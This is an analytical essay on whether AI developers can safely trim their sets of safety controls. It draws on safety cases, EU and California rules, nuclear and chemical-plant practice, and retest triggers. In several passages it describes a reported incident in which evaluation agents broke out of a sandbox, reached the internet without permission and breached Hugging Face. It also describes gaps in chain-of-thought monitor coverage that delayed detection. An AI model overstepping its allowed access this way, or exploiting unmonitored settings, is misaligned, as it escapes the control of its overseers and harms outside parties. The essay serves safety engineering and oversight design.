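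| Risk stays tolerable if one control in S fails | runs of S with each control failed in turn |
| Every control in S runs wherever the agent does | logs of which controls ran in each session |
| Someone acts on alerts in time | response records and drills |
| The team will notice if any of this changes | live monitoring and a list of events that trigger a retest |

An ablation supplies the evidence about S's measured risk, both when all its controls work and when one has failed. The other five steps need other evidence, so a team that presents its ablation as the whole safety case has skipped them.

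Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) reports that developers test controls both singly and in combination. Testing one control at a time finds its weaknesses early and locates them precisely. Combined tests are closer to deployment and can reveal problems among controls that each work correctly alone, so a claim about the reduced set S needs a combined test. Many developers also give their testers at least as much access as they expect real attackers to have, such as higher rate limits or the model's weights. If S passes under those conditions, the measured risk is more likely to overestimate the risk from ordinary attackers.

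Some developers have begun to document their assessments in a format inspired by safety cases, with claims, evidence and critical assumptions. The Frontier Model Forum cites as an example Anthropic's report on the safeguards for its Claude 4 model, which includes operating requirements that must be met for the safeguards to stay effective. A reduced control set should have such requirements too, since it has fewer controls to fall back on if one is not met.

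*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) questions whether safety cases suit a technology that changes this fast. Engineers designed safety cases for mature systems, and a safety case can't rule out unknown risks, so it may create a false sense of safety. The paper also calls the evidence on how well AI controls work "severely limited", because many are recent and some have no sustained record in real use. The objection to safety cases is strongest against the first step in the table, since no amount of testing can show that a list of harms is complete. But a team that drops controls without a safety case can't rule out unknown harms either, and it has no written record of that gap.

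Meeting every limit may not be enough either. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers in safety-critical industries often have to show that they cannot reasonably reduce risk any further. Suppose five controls give a leak rate of 0.8%, and a sixth that is easy to add would lower it to 0.3%. The sixth control isn't needed to meet a 1% limit, but under the stricter principle developers would have to keep it unless its drawbacks outweigh the half-point reduction. A minimal set is therefore the right goal only if reductions below the limit aren't worth the drawbacks of further controls.

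### What regulators ask for

Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act, and those that sign are expected to provide evidence about their safeguards. According to Ziosi and colleagues, a developer has to set criteria for acceptable risk and add a safety margin, which should allow for attackers getting around the mitigations or somebody deactivating them. The developer also has to give its reasons for deploying, and reassess the risk after adding mitigations. If the risk is still unacceptable, it should add more mitigations, halt the deployment or recall the model. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave out the safety margin.

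That margin can decide whether a set passes. Gomez's two controls together met a 10% limit with an upper bound of 8%, if the runs were independent. If a company had reserved 3 percentage points for circumvention, the pair would have needed an upper bound below 7% and would have failed. For deactivation, the company can base the margin on measurements from the runs in which one control had failed.

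California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish frameworks for assessing catastrophic risk, including loss of control over AI systems. Carlucci and colleagues object that neither this law nor the EU code defines loss of control precisely enough to guide consistent oversight. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company's practices align with both.

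These duties may not cover every system that needs controls. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the breach probably falls outside the AI Act's reporting rules, because the Act exempts testing done before a product reaches the market. A company could then have a well-documented control set for its product and much less documentation for the version it runs internally.

### The case for fewer controls

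Extra controls add cost and delay, and they can interfere with one another. Alotaibi and Ahmed's full stack refused far more harmless prompts than the guard model alone but was not measurably better against their main attack. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that layers can substitute for one another to some extent, since a model with stronger safety training might need fewer restrictions on who can use it.

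Monitors also rely on the same people to check their alerts, and those people have limited time. Küsters argues that being able to detect a problem in one agent's record is very different from raising useful alerts across millions of records. A monitor that wrongly flags one run in 10,000 would raise 100 false alarms in a million runs. If each takes half an hour to check, that is 50 hours of work, and a second monitor with its own false alarms could double it. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so some false alarms will also stop legitimate work.

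A layer can also reassure people without protecting anyone. Managers who counted BARBICAN's ineffective arbitrator as a fourth layer, for example, might approve a riskier use than they would with three. Monitoring carries this danger in particular because, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, it mainly detects and reports problems, which reduces risk only if someone responds in time. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation.

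### The case for keeping spares

The best recent evidence for keeping extra controls also comes from that breach. OpenAI uses automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) for signs of misbehavior. Before the breach, these monitors covered many of its main training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the hacking evaluations. OpenAI's technical report concludes that the monitoring system deployed by August would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the company's security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The alert that led to the discovery came on July 19, eight days after the break-in began.

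OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous. That is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, but it fails when the ranking of dangers is wrong. A team that trims its set of controls by ranked importance takes the same risk.

The evaluations also ran without the classifiers, system prompts and automatic reviewer that OpenAI uses in its products, because they were meant to find out what the models could do. OpenAI later ran what amounts to a small block ablation, measuring how often a model compromised infrastructure outside its task, first with a simple research prompt and then with the production system prompt and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools). In preliminary experiments, the rate with the production versions was less than a hundredth of the original. The prompt and the harness changed together, so the result doesn't show how much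 each contributed. OpenAI gives only the ratio, so we also can't tell how often the model still compromised outside infrastructure.

The finding about the monitors also needs some caution. OpenAI used hindsight to improve the monitors' recall for this kind of behavior, so the August system may have had an advantage over a July system. Paging someone also doesn't by itself stop an agent. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent reach the internet without permission. On July 5, OpenAI opened a security incident over related activity, fixed some of the weaknesses and resumed the evaluations. The people handling that incident didn't know how significant the communication between agents was.

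Both sides of the dispute can cite this incident. Someone who favours small sets can say that OpenAI already had enough controls and should have switched them on. A tenth product safeguard wouldn't have helped if the decision to test without safeguards had removed it along with the other nine. That is a common-cause failure, with a management decision as the cause. Someone who favours spare controls can reply that a validated sandbox failed in a way nobody had foreseen, and that only a different kind of control could have caught the agents in time. The second argument seems stronger, as long as one decision can't disable both the spare and the controls it backs up.

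OpenAI drew a similar conclusion, calling in its report for several overlapping and independent controls for each security objective, spread across prevention, detection and mitigation. It also now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. This rule bases coverage on the model's capabilities, so OpenAI relies less on guessing which work is dangerous.

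Whether a particular spare is worth its cost depends partly on numbers that an ablation can't supply. Let q be the yearly chance of a serious failure that gets past S, s the chance that the spare stops it, and D the damage it would do. The spare pays for itself when:

q × s × D > yearly cost of the spare

If the damage is $10 million and the spare has a 50% chance of stopping it (s = 0.5) and costs $50,000 a year, the spare is worth keeping when q is above 1% a year. Tests can estimate s for known attacks, but q includes failures nobody has thought of, so two people can agree on every test result and still disagree about whether to keep the spare.

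A team can also keep a control without running it on every action. For example, the team could run a dropped monitor on a random sample of logged sessions after they end. This causes no delays or false refusals and shows some of what S misses, though too late to prevent it. The Frontier Model Forum considers such retrospective analysis cost-effective, but warns that keeping logs raises privacy concerns.

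### Low-importance parts in nuclear and chemical plants

US nuclear regulation has a formal version of this compromise. The rule 10 CFR 50.69, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 2004, lets operators sort a plant's equipment by how much it matters to risk, partly using importance measures. If equipment counts as safety-related under the older rules but matters little to risk, the operator can replace special requirements, such as those for quality assurance and some kinds of testing and reporting, with less demanding ones.

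The rule doesn't let the operator remove the equipment, and the operator must have reasonable confidence that it would work in the accidents the plant was designed to withstand. The operator must also preserve defence in depth, show that any increase in the risk of a severe accident is small, and assess whole systems instead of hand-picked components. It must then review the sorting against plant changes and operating experience at least once every two refuelling outages.

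For AI, this would mean spending less on maintaining and testing a low-scoring control while keeping it able to work. But nuclear engineers have decades of failure records for pumps and valves, and few AI controls have a comparable history, so AI developers have reason to be slower to relax requirements than nuclear operators are.

In layer of protection analysis, a method used for chemical plants, engineers count a safeguard as a layer only if it can stop the accident by itself, it is independent of the event that starts the accident and of every other layer they count, and they can check that it works. They then multiply the rate of the starting event by each layer's probability of failure. If a dangerous rise in pressure happens once in ten years, and one layer fails one time in 10 and another one time in 100, the expected rate is one accident in 10,000 years.

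Many AI stacks would have fewer layers by this count. The flagging monitor and its reviewer, for example, would count as one layer. Two AI judges that miss the same actions would not both get full credit. If the accident begins with the model pursuing a goal of its own, safety training can't count as a layer against it, because the training has already failed.

Engineers can keep a safeguard running even if they give it no credit in their risk calculation. An AI team could likewise base its safety case on a minimal set of controls and keep some others running without relying on them in the case.

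By the same reasoning, a vendor's list of "minimum viable" safety controls is a proposal about which controls to rely on. It becomes evidence only after someone has tested that set on the system in question against stated limits.

### When to reopen the claim

Before it drops any control, a team should write down which events will reopen the claim:

- the model changes, including through fine-tuning, new tools or permission to work for longer
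- the agent gets new users, new data or a new setting, such as internal testing
- someone edits a control, its threshold, its instructions or its routing
- logs show that a control in S ran in fewer sessions than the claim assumed
- an attacker or a tester finds a method that the tests did not include
- an incident or near miss occurs, or nobody acts on a serious alert
- live rates of harm, refusals or alerts move outside the range seen in the tests
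- a fixed period passes without a retest

The last item guards against changes too small to trigger any of the others. OpenAI warns that security gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. Carlucci and colleagues modelled a generic AI company from public documents and reached a similar conclusion. The company's code reviewers would check each change separately, and nobody would assess the combined effect. Ordinary variations in practice could also gradually make the safeguards less accurate and less independent.

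The team should restore a control when live data no longer support the safety claim, rather than wait for proof that the claim is false. Suppose the team claims that fewer than 1% of sessions end in harm and audits 1,000 random sessions. Five harmful sessions would push the upper 95% confidence limit just above 1%, so the audit would no longer support the claim. Showing that the rate exceeds 1% would take about 16. If the team waited for 16, it would be requiring stronger evidence to restore a control than to remove it.

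When one of these events occurs, the safest response is to switch the dropped controls back on, if they still work with the current system, and then retest both sets. Someone needs the authority to do this quickly. Carlucci and colleagues found a named authority that could expand a model's deployment in the public frameworks they studied, but none that could contract it. Companies may have one they haven't disclosed.

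For example, OpenAI retested its long-running model by replaying a small set of situations in which it had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. Replaying past failures is a good first check, but OpenAI had used insights from these failures to build the safeguards. A reopened claim therefore also needs to be tested on cases that played no part in the design of the controls.
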